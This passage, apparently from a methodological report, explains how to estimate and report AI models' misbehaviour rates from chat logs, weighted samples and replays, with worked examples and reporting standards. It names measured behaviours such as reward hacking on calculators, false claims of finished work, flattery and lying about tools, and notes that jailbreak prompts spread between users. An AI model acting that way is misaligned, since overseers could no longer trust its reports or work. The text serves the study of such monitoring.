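Chatbot logs have the same weakness. If a product begins to suggest follow-up questions such as "Could this be something serious?", the share of anxious health conversations may rise even if users are no more worried than before. With a classifier trained on last year's conversations, the rise would look like a change in users.

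The errors of Google Flu Trends were also avoidable. They were similar from one week to the next, so regular comparison with the CDC's figures would have revealed them. Projecting the CDC's older data forward gave an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's system. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the search data added useful information to the slower, more reliable CDC data. Researchers can use a regular sample of human labels to correct an automatic grader in the same way.

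### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

A software release can change a model's behaviour for every user overnight, whereas a new virus variant usually takes weeks or months to spread. Rules like CUSUM gain power by adding up several weeks of data, so they are too slow for the first days after a release, when directly comparing the old and new versions is more useful. Past seasons are also less helpful as a baseline, because last year's model may no longer be in use.

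Resetting the expected rate after every release would hide gradual worsening. If each of five versions shows an unwanted behaviour 10% more often than the one before, the rate rises by 61% in all, but an alarm that resets with each release may never go off. A developer should also compare each version with a fixed limit or a much older version.

Most bad replies are not contagious. Giving one user a flattering answer does not make a model more likely to flatter the next, so the growth curves that epidemiologists fit to outbreaks generally do not apply. Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards are an exception, because people can share them.

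An AI developer often builds the model it monitors, chooses the grader and decides which results to publish, whereas a health department does not create the virus it tracks. However, a developer can replay last month's conversations with a new model to see what would have happened, which epidemiologists cannot do with past patients.

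## Applying a finding to other users and later dates

A conduct rate describes one set of conversations, with one model, over one period. Readers usually want to know about other users or later dates. Applying the rate to them requires assumptions that the original study can't test by itself.

### Temporal validity

The political scientist Kevin Munger uses the term temporal validity for the degree to which a finding holds at a later date. He developed the idea for research on social media in *The Limited Value of Non-Replicable Field Experiments in Contexts With Low Temporal Validity* (2019) and *Temporal Validity as Meta-Science* (2023). Findings are always applied after the data are collected, so every application is an extrapolation in time. This hardly matters where conditions barely change, but a social media platform's features and users may both change before a study is published.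 Munger argues that in such a field, a huge experiment that nobody can repeat is worth less than readers might infer from its small margin of error.

How long a result applies depends on how long the conditions that produced it last. The finding that requests for recipes peak in the early evening depends on when people cook, so it will probably outlast several models. A refusal rate measured on one snapshot of GPT-4o may be of little use once OpenAI retires that snapshot.

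Researchers can also study how quickly results go out of date. They could repeat a measurement after one, three, six and twelve months and see how the typical difference from the original result grows over time. OpenAI already has some of the data needed to do this for its replay forecasts. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.2's behaviour from GPT-5.1 traffic and also from older GPT-5 traffic, so comparing the two sets of errors would give a first idea of how much accuracy is lost when the traffic is a few months older.

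### What carrying a rate over requires

The weighted average shows which assumptions are necessary. If w′_k is the share of stratum k in the new setting and r_k is the rate that the study measured in that stratum, the rate in the new setting is

R_new = Σ w′_k r_k.

This holds if researchers know the new traffic mix, the study covered every stratum in it, and each stratum's rate is the same in both settings.

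Suppose a model gives unsafe advice in 2% of health conversations and 0.1% of others. In a consumer app where health is 10% of traffic, the overall rate is 0.29%. In a product for hospitals where health is 80% of traffic, the same rates would give 1.62%. But nurses ask different health questions from the general public, so the true rate for their questions might be 1% or 4%.

The assumption of stable rates is especially doubtful over time, because the model changes. Having the current model answer old conversations (replay) partly solves this problem. The rates are then up to date, and only the users' side of the data is old.

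### Raking

Volunteers rarely resemble the users that a claim is about. If researchers know some facts about those users, they can weight the volunteers to match. Raking does this one characteristic at a time. For example, if 100 people donate their conversations, 75 of them men and 55 under 30, while the product's users are 55% men and 40% under 30, raking adjusts the weights to match the share of men, then the share under 30, and repeats both steps until both shares match.

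1. Multiply every man's weight by 55/75 and every woman's by 45/25. The share of men is now right, but 51% of the weighted sample is under 30.
2. Multiply the weight of everyone under 30 by 40/51 and everyone else's by 60/49. The ages are now right, but the share of men has slipped to 52.8%.
3. Repeat both steps until the weights stop changing, which takes about three rounds here.

| | Donors | Share after raking | Relative weight | Rate of flattery |
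|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 30 | 45 | 26.7% | 0.59 | 2% |
| Women under 30 | 10 | 13.3% | 1.33 | 4% |
| Men 30 and over | 30 | 28.3% | 0.94 | 3% |
| Women 30 and over | 15 | 31.7% | 2.11 | 6% |

If everyone donates the same number of conversations, raking raises the estimated rate from 3.1% to 3.8%. It also makes the estimate less precise, because unequal weights multiply the variance by roughly n × Σw² / (Σw)², which is 1.27 here. The 100 donors therefore give about the same precision as 79 unweighted donors.

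Raking needs only the total for each characteristic, which developers are more likely to publish than figures for combinations of characteristics. But it takes the relationship between age and gender from the donors, so the share of older women can be wrong even when the totals for age and gender are both right.

### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, can handle many characteristics and their combinations. It divides people into narrow cells, such as women aged 30 to 44 in Brazil on the free plan. A regression estimates the conduct rate r̂_j in each cell. Poststratification then averages the cells according to N_j, the number of conversations that each contributes to the target population:

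estimate = Σ N_j r̂_j / Σ N_j.

Most cells contain few donors, so the regression pulls their rates towards those of similar cells. In a simple version, which pulls every cell towards the overall average, the cell's own data get a weight of

n_j / (n_j + σ²/τ²),

where n_j is the number of conversations in the cell, σ² is the variance within cells and τ² is the variance of the true rates between cells. Suppose the average rate is 5% and the cells' true rates typically differ from it by 2 percentage points. Then σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, τ² is 0.02² = 0.0004, and their ratio is about 119. If two of a cell's ten conversations show the behaviour, its own data get a weight of 8%, and the estimate is 6.2% instead of 20%. If 200 of 1,000 do, the estimate is 18.4%.

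MRP had a well-known success in election polling when Wei Wang, David Rothschild and colleagues (2015) used it on polls of Xbox players taken before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample, yet the adjusted estimates came close to the result. The pollsters had also asked people how they voted in 2008, which is an excellent predictor of how they would vote in 2012. A user's age and country are probably much weaker predictors of whether a model will flatter them.

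Neither method can supply conversations that nobody donated. If no donor runs an agent, MRP will still produce a rate for agent sessions, but that rate comes entirely from the regression's assumptions. The methods also don't correct for differences that researchers didn't record. Someone willing to share a chat history may have fewer embarrassing conversations than another person of the same age, country and plan. Conversations from 2024 still reflect what people asked in 2024, even after they are weighted to match the ages of users in 2026.

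### How opt-in collections select people

WildChat's chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a website where developers host models and demonstrations. It attracted people who knew the site, wanted free access and did not mind having their conversations published. Software also sent it prompts. Hicke and Tomlinson classify a conversation as templated if its first 500 characters appear in at least 100 conversations, and 39% of the conversations in WildChat's largest release are templated. The most common template, with 200,698 copies, makes the model play a character called Zexy in group chats for the game Blockman Go.

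Hicke and Tomlinson find that WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users. On a measure that is 0 for identical mixes of topics, WildChat differs by 0.19 from Copilot's most active users and by 0.28 from its least active ones. Nearly 95% of WildChat's apparent users have only one conversation, but some of them may still be heavy users of chatbots. A person whose internet address changes counts as several users, and someone who talks to other chatbots every day may visit WildChat only once. Copilot is also an imperfect standard for typical use, because in 2024 it was part of a search engine and people used it largely for simple factual lookups.

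ShareChat consists of conversations that users made public through a link. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for addresses that match the link formats of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, and found 142,808 conversations. The collection includes only conversations that users thought were worth sharing and whose links the Archive had saved.

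Yan and colleagues argue that using shared conversations avoids the observer effect, in which people behave differently because they know that researchers will read what they write. That is an advantage over WildChat. But people decide whether to share a conversation after seeing the reply, so the reply can affect which conversations are in the sample, as it does when people give a thumbs-up. If a model invents a source in 1% of conversations, and users share 0.5% of those and 0.1% of the others, the rate among shared conversations is 4.8%. Weighting by age or country would not correct this. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat and 6.05% in WildChat, and part of that gap may come from what people are willing to post in public. Replaying the conversations would remove the direct effect of the last reply on selection, but not the effect of the topic or earlier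 replies.

Donated histories largely avoid both problems, because people wrote the messages before they heard of the study and usually hand over everything in their account. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users on Prolific and paid them $5 for their conversations, plus smaller sums for a survey and other files. The donors lived in the United States and four European countries, and supplied 138,231 conversations dated from December 2022 to January 2026. Of the donors, 61% were men and 30% paid for the Plus plan.

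Karnam and colleagues report that ChatGPT presented itself in human-like terms in 47.1% of its messages, and that this share doubled over the study period. Each donor needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes people who tried ChatGPT and lost interest, so the figure describes committed users and may differ for occasional ones. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million apparent users would meet these requirements. The number of donors also limits the figure's precision. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, conversations from 300 people can never give a more precise estimate than 3,000 independent conversations would.

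*How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), covers countries that earlier donation studies had missed. Its 1,252 donors came from Clickworker, a site for small paid online tasks, and supplied 202,590 conversations. The study set no minimum number of conversations per donor, and the median donor had 60, so more than half would have been ineligible for the Prolific study.

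Roy Chowdhury and Garimella state that the sample does not represent the four countries. Two-thirds of the donors are men, many are students, and all do paid work online. Personal use accounts for 55–64% of conversations in every country, but the share of work would probably be higher among people with office jobs. Some of the trends are more convincing than the percentages themselves. Conversations in which people express themselves, without asking for information or for a task to be done, grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. The share also rose among the same users over time, so new kinds of users can't fully explain the increase.

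### Testing WildChat against real traffic

OpenAI has both WildChat and its own logs, so it could check whether the two produce similar results. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 random conversations from the older release of WildChat, which covers April 2023 to May 2024. Five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, each wrote a new final reply for every conversation. A grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the rates with those in each model's real ChatGPT traffic.

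For 95% of the predictions, the error was at most 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 11. If the predicted rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, the true rate would usually be between 1 and 110. That is a wide range, but the behaviours' rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so predictions from WildChat could still distinguish common behaviours from rare ones.

WildChat was also moderately good at ranking models. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each behaviour, the WildChat ranking had an average correlation of 0.57 with the real one. For five models, this means roughly seven of the ten pairs were in the right order. Williams and colleagues report a similar figure of 63.9% for pairs of models, where guessing would give 50%.

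### Why the two OpenAI texts give different errors

Williams and colleagues report a mean error of a factor of 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The 2.44 is not directly comparable with the factor of 11, because it is an average, while 11 is the limit that 95% of the errors stay within.

The averages differ too. For misalignment, such as lying about tools, the mean error is 2.5 in the paper by Williams and colleagues and 3.6 in Sheahan and Carroll's post. Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to adding o3 and GPT-5 to the paper's three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If all five models count equally, the error for the two added models must average about 5 or 6. For the three shared models, the post's average error across all behaviours is roughly 3, which is closer to 2.44. The lists of behaviours also differ slightly,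 as the post includes biological risks but leaves out sexual content involving minors and reasoning about being tested.

In the post, prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including calculator hacking and false claims of finished work, as for the other behaviours. A few very large misses probably account for most of this difference, and the figure does not mean that a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 37. The 19 behaviours and five models give 95 predictions, of which only about five can have missed by more than a factor of 11. For the 30 agent-related predictions to have a simple average of at least 37, those five would have to miss by a factor of more than 160 on average.

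The label "agent-related" is also imprecise, since the six behaviours include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, which occur in ordinary chats. The comparison used ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agent sessions than Codex traffic. The results give reason for caution about agents, but they do not show how well WildChat would predict behaviour in real programming sessions.

### What outside researchers can take from the test

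Sheahan and Carroll ran both sides of the comparison with the safety software that surrounds ChatGPT. Outside researchers have to use the API, and Kirgis and colleagues found that the same named model behaved quite differently there than in ChatGPT. Outside researchers' replays may therefore not be as accurate as OpenAI's own.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the mean error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. The larger increase makes sense, because the grader then has only a certain-sounding answer from which to judge whether the model was unsure.

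It is less clear whether WildChat prompts work for testing other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of them through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-risk scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

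Neither ranking measures real traffic. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both methods may mostly pick up general quality, such as how often a model makes things up or refuses without good reason. They also worry that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 reversed only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Another company could compare WildChat replays with its own logs to find out whether the replays reflect real traffic for its models.

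### How a skewed sample can give useful rates

Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat does not represent typical users, but Sheahan and Carroll find it surprisingly accurate. They differ partly because they used different releases. Most of the common templates appear in bursts after September 2024, and the older release, which OpenAI used, ends in May of that year. One exception is a template for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. It makes up 4.6% of the large release and may well be in the older one too.

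The more important reason is mathematical. Let v_k be the share of stratum k in WildChat and w_k its share in the target population. If the rates within strata are the same in both, a replay on WildChat estimates

Σ v_k r_k = Σ (v_k / w_k) × w_k r_k,

while the true rate is Σ w_k r_k. Each part of the true rate is multiplied by v_k / w_k, the factor by which WildChat over-represents that stratum. The overall rate can't be wrong by more than the largest of these factors in either direction.

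In Hicke and Tomlinson's figures for the least active users of each product, creative writing is 6.2 times as common in WildChat as in Copilot, and travel is 5.3 times as common in Copilot as in WildChat. The ratios for other topics lie between these two. WildChat would therefore be a very poor guide to how many people plan holidays with a chatbot. But if the rate of a given conduct within each topic is the same in both products, WildChat's estimate of the overall rate would be at most 6.2 times too high or 5.3 times too low for these Copilot users.

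In practice the error is usually smaller, because few behaviours occur in only one topic. Here are two invented ones:

| | Rate in creative writing | Rate elsewhere | Overall, Copilot mix | Overall, WildChat mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.037% | 0.124% |
| False claims of a search | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.0020% | 0.0018% |

WildChat's rate for sexual content is 3.4 times too high, which would be a serious error in a published estimate. But it correctly shows that sexual content is much more common than false claims of a search. If a new model halved the rate of sexual content in both kinds of conversation, the WildChat rate would also halve. Ranking two models by their WildChat rates could give the wrong order if one did better in creative writing and the other did better elsewhere, as in the earlier comparison of free and paid plans.

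The limit no longer applies when a kind of conversation is missing from the dataset. WildChat contains almost no long sessions with tools, so v_k / w_k is close to zero for them. If a behaviour occurs only in such sessions, WildChat may contain no cases of it, however common it is in real use. This is a plausible reason for the few very large errors in the agent-related categories.

Conversations on the same topic can also differ in ways that affect a finding. About two-thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. If flattery builds up over a long conversation about a relationship, a sample of short ones on the same topic will miss most of it.

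### How fast use changes

WildChat's accuracy after two to three years does not mean that use has been stable. OpenAI's Signals data show large changes over roughly the same period. The latest release, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, appeared on 26 October 2026 and classifies a million consumer messages from each month. These are some of the shares that Rijo found in its files:

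| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users aged 18–24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |

Some topics changed much faster than others. If each topic's share changed by a constant percentage each month, the share for writing would halve in about 39 months, the share for technical help would halve in about 17 months, and the share for images and other media would double in about 12 months.

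These figures can be used to estimate roughly how long a conduct rate stays accurate. Suppose a model falsely claims to have checked its answer in 2% of technical conversations and 0.1% of others. The overall rate is 0.36% with the July 2024 traffic mix and 0.19% with the September 2026 mix, although the model has not changed. If the shift was steady, the rate fell by a tenth of its original value about every five and a half months. A developer who needs a figure accurate to within 10% would have to update the traffic mix used in the calculation at least twice a year.

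Signals excludes Codex, which OpenAI thinks is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT, so the decline in technical help does not mean that people program less with AI. A model's conduct in programming may therefore matter more than before, even as programming's share of the consumer log shrinks. Claims from an opt-in sample weighted with Signals should be limited to adults' consumer accounts. The age shares in Signals are shares of messages, so they are the wrong target for weighting a sample of people.

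### The smaller rise in information-seeking

Even published trends can change between releases. In 2025, Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reported OpenAI's finding that information-seeking had grown from 14% to 24% of use within a year. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 release, information-seeking accounts for about one in five messages and shows a smaller increase than in the earlier data.

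The reason is uncertain, but sampling error is far too small to be the explanation. An earlier release of Signals used 100,000 messages a month, which gives a share of 20% a standard error of only 0.13 percentage points. Rijo says the classifier's written instructions are unchanged, but OpenAI may have run them on a different model.

The share may really have peaked in 2025 and then fallen as people made more images and asked for more advice, or OpenAI's sample may have changed. The new release has ten times as many messages for every month, so OpenAI must have sampled the old months again. Users who deleted their accounts or opted out of training in the meantime would be missing from the 2024 figures as well. The age rule may also be stricter. Signals originally left out only users with a declared age under 18, while version 3.0 covers accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which would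 also leave out people who never declared an age.

Researchers can narrow this down by comparing the same months in both datasets. If version 3.0 also shows about 24% for mid-2025, the share has since fallen. If it shows a lower figure, the sampling or grading has changed, and joining the old series to the new one would create a false decline.

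## What a study should report

Readers can judge how far a conduct rate applies only if they know how the researchers obtained it. This invented abstract leaves most of that out:

> We graded 200,000 conversations with Assistant X from one week in August 2026. The model invented a source in 0.8% of them (95% interval 0.76–0.84%). People who use Assistant X therefore rarely see invented sources. The model behind it is truthful, and we expect its successors to be at least as reliable.

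### Four claims of rising strength

The abstract makes four claims, each harder to support than the one before:

| Claim about | What it says | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The window | X invented a source in 0.8% of that week's conversations | A known frame, random selection or correct weights, a grader with measured errors, a clustered interval |
| The product | X's users rarely meet invented sources | All of the above, plus data on the plans and users outside the frame, and several weeks from different seasons |
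| The model | The model is truthful | Rates within each topic, replays of the same conversations through other models, similar results in more than one product |
| The future | Later models will do at least as well | Forecasts that researchers recorded before earlier releases and scored afterwards, with better results than an assumption of no change |

One good sample can fully support a claim about the period it covers. For claims about the whole product, survey researchers have a rule in the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). The code, which binds the association's members, permits only claims about populations "that are warranted by the sampling frames and other methods employed". Under this rule, a week of consumer conversations can't support a claim about all of X's users if many of them have business accounts.

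A claim about a model has to state the conditions it was tested under, because the model's behaviour depends on what users ask. Calling a model "truthful" is too broad, but researchers could show that one snapshot invents sources less often than another in the same conversations. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, running 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each suggestion to seek outside help, up to ten times. On average, the least persistent chatbot kept recommending help through 0.01 refusals and the most persistent through 9.94.

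Every chatbot received the same script, so differences between users can't explain this gap. The result is strong evidence about the models as Nepal and colleagues ran them, through an API and without a system prompt. It does not show how often real users have such conversations or how the consumer apps would have responded.

The audit's five pairs of consecutive versions are weak evidence for a forecast about later releases. The newer version gave up sooner in every pair, but the pairs come from only three developers. Even if each pair were independent and equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way one time in 16. Nepal and colleagues conclude only that nobody should assume a newer version is safer, and that each release needs its own test.

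### The reporting list

A log study should report the following:

1. The target population, the frame and every exclusion, with the number of conversations each exclusion removed. Readers need these numbers to work out how far the missing conversations could change the rate.
2. The unit and the weights. Rates per reply, per conversation and per user can differ several-fold, and an unweighted sample may mostly describe a group that the researchers oversampled.
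3. The exact dates and hours, with the time zone. What people ask changes with the time of day, the weekday and the school year.
4. The snapshots that answered, the share of units from each, and all known changes to the system prompt, routing, safeguards and tools. An average over two versions may be wrong for both.
5. The share of each tier and the rate within it. Readers whose users have a different mix of plans can then recalculate the overall rate.
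6. The grader's version and instructions, its sensitivity and specificity, and the number of human labels behind each figure. For a rare behaviour, false alarms can outnumber real cases.
7. Intervals that allow for clustering by user and for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. The simple formula can make an estimate look several times more precise than it is.
8. A rerun on a second window, preferably in a different season. A single window gives no direct evidence of how much the rate varies over time.
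9. The date or event after which the estimate needs renewing. People go on quoting old rates after the model has changed.

A developer can report most of these items in a few lines, because its records already contain the information. The human labels and the rerun take more work. If a rerun isn't feasible, the study should limit its claims to the window it sampled.

### From an overclaim to a supported claim

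Suppose the study in the invented abstract sampled 260,000 conversations from 3–9 August, all from consumers who allowed X's developer to train on their conversations. The researchers dropped 60,000 conversations with attached files, leaving 200,000 from 20,000 users, ten from each. When people checked the grader, it had caught 160 of 200 confirmed cases, a sensitivity of 80%, and wrongly flagged 15 of 5,000 clean conversations, a specificity of 99.7%.

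The Rogan–Gladen correction lowers the rate to (0.8 − 0.3) / (80 − 0.3), or 0.63%. The interval in the abstract assumes that conversations are independent and the grader is perfect. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, which raises the standard error of the uncorrected rate from 0.020 to 0.033 percentage points. The specificity estimate adds more uncertainty, because it is based on 15 false alarms and has a standard error of 0.077 points. The corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.11 points and an interval of 0.42% to 0.84%, more than five times as wide as the original.

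The researchers then repeat the study in October with the same snapshot and the same sample size:

| | 3–9 August | 12–18 October |
|---|---|---|
| Coursework as a share of conversations | 5% | 20% |
| Corrected rate in coursework | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Corrected rate in other conversations | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Corrected overall rate | 0.63% | 1.0% |

The overall rate rose by more than half because students came back, and the model's conduct within each kind of conversation stayed the same. A supported abstract would read:

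> One snapshot of the model behind Assistant X invented a source in 0.6% of conversations on 3–9 August 2026 (95% interval 0.4–0.8%) and in 1.0% on 12–18 October (0.8–1.2%). The sample came from consumers who allowed training on their conversations, and the intervals allow for clustering by user and for grader error. The rate was about 3% in coursework and 0.5% in other conversations in both weeks, but coursework grew from 5% to 20% of conversations. We excluded business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files, which were 23% of the August sample. These estimates need renewing by April 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the model, its system prompt or its search tool.

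This version contains claims about two windows and a limited claim about how the model behaves by topic. It also lets readers test how the exclusions affect the rate. For instance, if the model invented sources in 2% of the excluded conversations with files, the August rate would be 0.94% instead of 0.63%.

### What existing standards cover

Several professions have written reporting standards that overlap with the list. *The STROBE reporting checklist*, published by the EQUATOR Network, has 22 items that observational studies in epidemiology should report, including the number of people at each stage of selection, the relevant dates, how the researchers handled missing data, and the likely direction and size of any bias.

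*The REporting of studies Conducted using Observational Routinely-collected health Data (RECORD) Statement* (Benchimol, Smeeth and colleagues, 2015) adds 13 items for studies of routine health data, such as hospital records. It closely fits deployment logs, because hospitals and AI companies both collect their records for purposes other than research. The items require researchers to describe how much of the database they could access, how they filtered it and whether anyone had validated the codes that select patients, and to discuss changes in eligibility over time. In a chat log, eligibility changes whenever a company alters its opt-out settings or moves customers to a plan outside the sampling frame.

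AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* (2026) are the most detailed on sampling. Researchers must state whether the sample is a probability sample, how they weighted it, and whether the margin of error allows for weighting and clustering. For opt-in samples, they may give a measure of precision only if they explain the model behind it. The June 2026 revision also requires them to say what they used AI for and how they validated its output.

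*Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, a guideline for studies in which researchers put health questions to chatbots. A review of 137 such studies preceded the guideline and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts. CHART requires studies to report the model's version, the day and place of each query, the full prompts and replies, and whether the graders knew which chatbot had answered.

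| Item on the list | STROBE with RECORD | AAPOR | CHART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame and exclusions, with counts | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Unit and weights | Partly | Yes | No |
| Dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Snapshot | No | No | Yes |
| Product changes during the study | No | No | Date of last update only |
| Tier shares | As a user characteristic | No | No |
| Grader errors | Partly | Validation, but not error rates | Grading process only |
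| Clustered intervals | Partly | For probability samples | No |
| Second window | No | No | Optional repeat queries |
| Renewal date | No | No | No |

The standards have these gaps because they were written for other kinds of study. STROBE, RECORD and AAPOR cover studies of patients and survey respondents, so they have no item for the model snapshot. In a CHART study the researchers write the prompts, so there is no traffic to sample. A log study needs CHART's items on the model, RECORD's on the database and AAPOR's on the sample, and would still have to add the product changes and the renewal date.

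Nepal and colleagues followed CHART and, where it applied, STROBE, so their methods are easy to check. They report the model settings, the script, the prompts for both AI graders, and the 407 empty replies they left out of the content analysis. But a study can follow both checklists without establishing how often its grader is wrong. One researcher labelled 100 replies and agreed with the main grader on 90.9% of judgements, but that figure does not give a false alarm rate for each behaviour.

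The grader's error rate matters for the rarer findings. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, the grader found 173 (2.0%) that asked what was stopping them. A false alarm rate of 1% would account for half of those, and even a check of 100 replies that found no errors could not rule out a rate of 3%. The conclusion that chatbots rarely ask is safe, since false alarms would make the true share even lower, and a grader that missed half the cases would raise it only to about 4%. The 2.0% figure is less certain, also because each opening message started 170 of the 2,550 conversations, ten for each chatbot, and the statistical section mentions no clustering by opener.

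### A log study with a plan

Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, studied a different kind of log, which recorded the requests ChatGPT's browsing agent made to their company's website, Glasp. The site has pages for many YouTube videos, but only some of these pages carry an article. They fixed three hypotheses and an analysis plan before the four-week window opened on 27 October 2026.

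The plan's main benefit is that a failed prediction stayed in the paper. The prediction was that ChatGPT would return to pages without an article more often than to pages with one. The adjusted rate was instead 0.84 times as high (95% interval 0.81–0.87). The paper does not present this reversal as a discovery, because the ratio was 0.96 when every fetch was counted, and 1.14 among pages that ChatGPT had already fetched at least four times before the window.

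A plan has to be specific to prevent convenient choices later. Watanabe and Nakayashiki's plan left ten decisions open, including the unit of analysis and the meaning of "re-fetch", and their paper lists nine deviations from it. They predicted that more than 30% of fetched pages would have had no recent visit from Google's or Bing's crawler, and the result was 57.8%. But the prediction was easy to meet, because they had already seen values of 41.9% and 54.8% for similar measures.

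The paper also shows why collection dates matter. The data for the first three days came from one late run, and from the fourth day on, AI assistants sent 2.3 times as many visits to the site per day. The late run may have lost records, or traffic may really have risen. ChatGPT sent 0.31 visits per fetch in the first three days and 0.88 afterwards, so the overall level is unreliable. The comparison between pages is much steadier. Pages with an article received 2.16 times as many visits as pages without one in the first period and 2.36 times as many in the second.

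Of the items on the reporting list, the study handles definitions, exclusions and clustering well. It has no second window, and it doesn't give the model version because the log identifies only the agent. The authors also withhold all absolute counts. They used an OpenAI model as a referee, and its review included a request for the sample sizes, which they declined to add.

### What European law requires

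Two sets of European Union rules might be expected to require such details. The first is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

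The Code commits developers to monitoring their models after release and gives eleven examples of methods, from user feedback to privacy-preserving analysis of logs. None of its monitoring measures calls for a sampling frame, exclusion counts, weights or error rates. Developers' reports to the EU's AI Office must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. These samples come from tests rather than real traffic, and five are too few to estimate a rate. A behaviour that occurs in 5% of outputs would be absent from all five samples 77% of the time.

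Other parts of the Code are closer to the reporting list. Developers must give the AI Office their system prompt and describe the versions in use. They must update the report, with a dated change log, when a model's capabilities or uses change materially, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. This is a renewal rule, but it covers the developer's assessment of severe risks and doesn't require anyone to remeasure a conduct rate. Developers must also report serious incidents with their dates and the model involved, but a list of incidents has no denominator, so it can't be turned into a rate.

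The second set of rules covers high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or credit decisions. *Article 72*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, requires their providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout a system's lifetime. It gives no sampling details either. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans, which could include such details.

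### The dispute over outside access

Even when a report is complete, outsiders have to trust the company that wrote it. Researchers who want access argue that a developer should not be the only one to choose the sample, run the grader and decide what to publish. The founders of the AI Observatory made this case about usage statistics. There is even less evidence on harm. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from a non-profit that works with companies and civil society groups, reviewed what 13 organisations had published. It found more public information on usage than ever, but the prevalence of harms remains unknown. It also warns that new commitments and laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

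Survey research offers a precedent for sharing data. AAPOR expects its members to make de-identified data available on request no later than a year after publication, or to explain why they can't.

Developers reply that conversations are much harder to anonymise than survey answers. Deleting the name column from a survey removes most of the risk, but someone who describes their illness, employer and divorce to a chatbot may be recognisable without a name. AAPOR itself now tells researchers to consider, before they release data, how someone could use readily available AI tools to identify participants.

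Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold details, and existing rules partly accept them. The EU Code lets companies remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish, and AAPOR lets pollsters describe a proprietary method in general terms. Another objection is the burden on developers. When the third draft of the Code appeared in March 2025, some industry bodies called its external risk assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

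Privacy is a convincing reason to withhold transcripts, but not dates, exclusion counts or grader errors, which identify nobody. The commercial argument is also weaker than it looks, because a study can report its counts without revealing a company's traffic. Glasp's study used every fetch in its window, so its counts would have revealed the site's traffic. A random sample of fixed size avoids this, because a figure such as "200,000 graded conversations" doesn't show how many the company handled.

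### Ways to check results without releasing transcripts

The simplest compromise is to publish aggregates detailed enough for others to recalculate the rates. A developer could release a table with one row for each combination of week, topic, tier and snapshot, showing the number of conversations graded, the number flagged and the weight. Outsiders could then standardise the rates to a different traffic mix, or separate changes in how people used the model from changes in how it behaved. The developer should merge rows with too few accounts into an "other" row so that the totals stay correct. Outsiders couldn't use the table to check whether the grader was right or the sample was fair.

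An audited query can. The outside researcher defines the behaviour, the developer runs the analysis on its own systems, and an auditor checks how it was done. One workable procedure is:

1. The auditor opens ordinary accounts and holds some conversations with the product.
2. The developer lists the identifiers of all conversations in the frame and gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone edited it.
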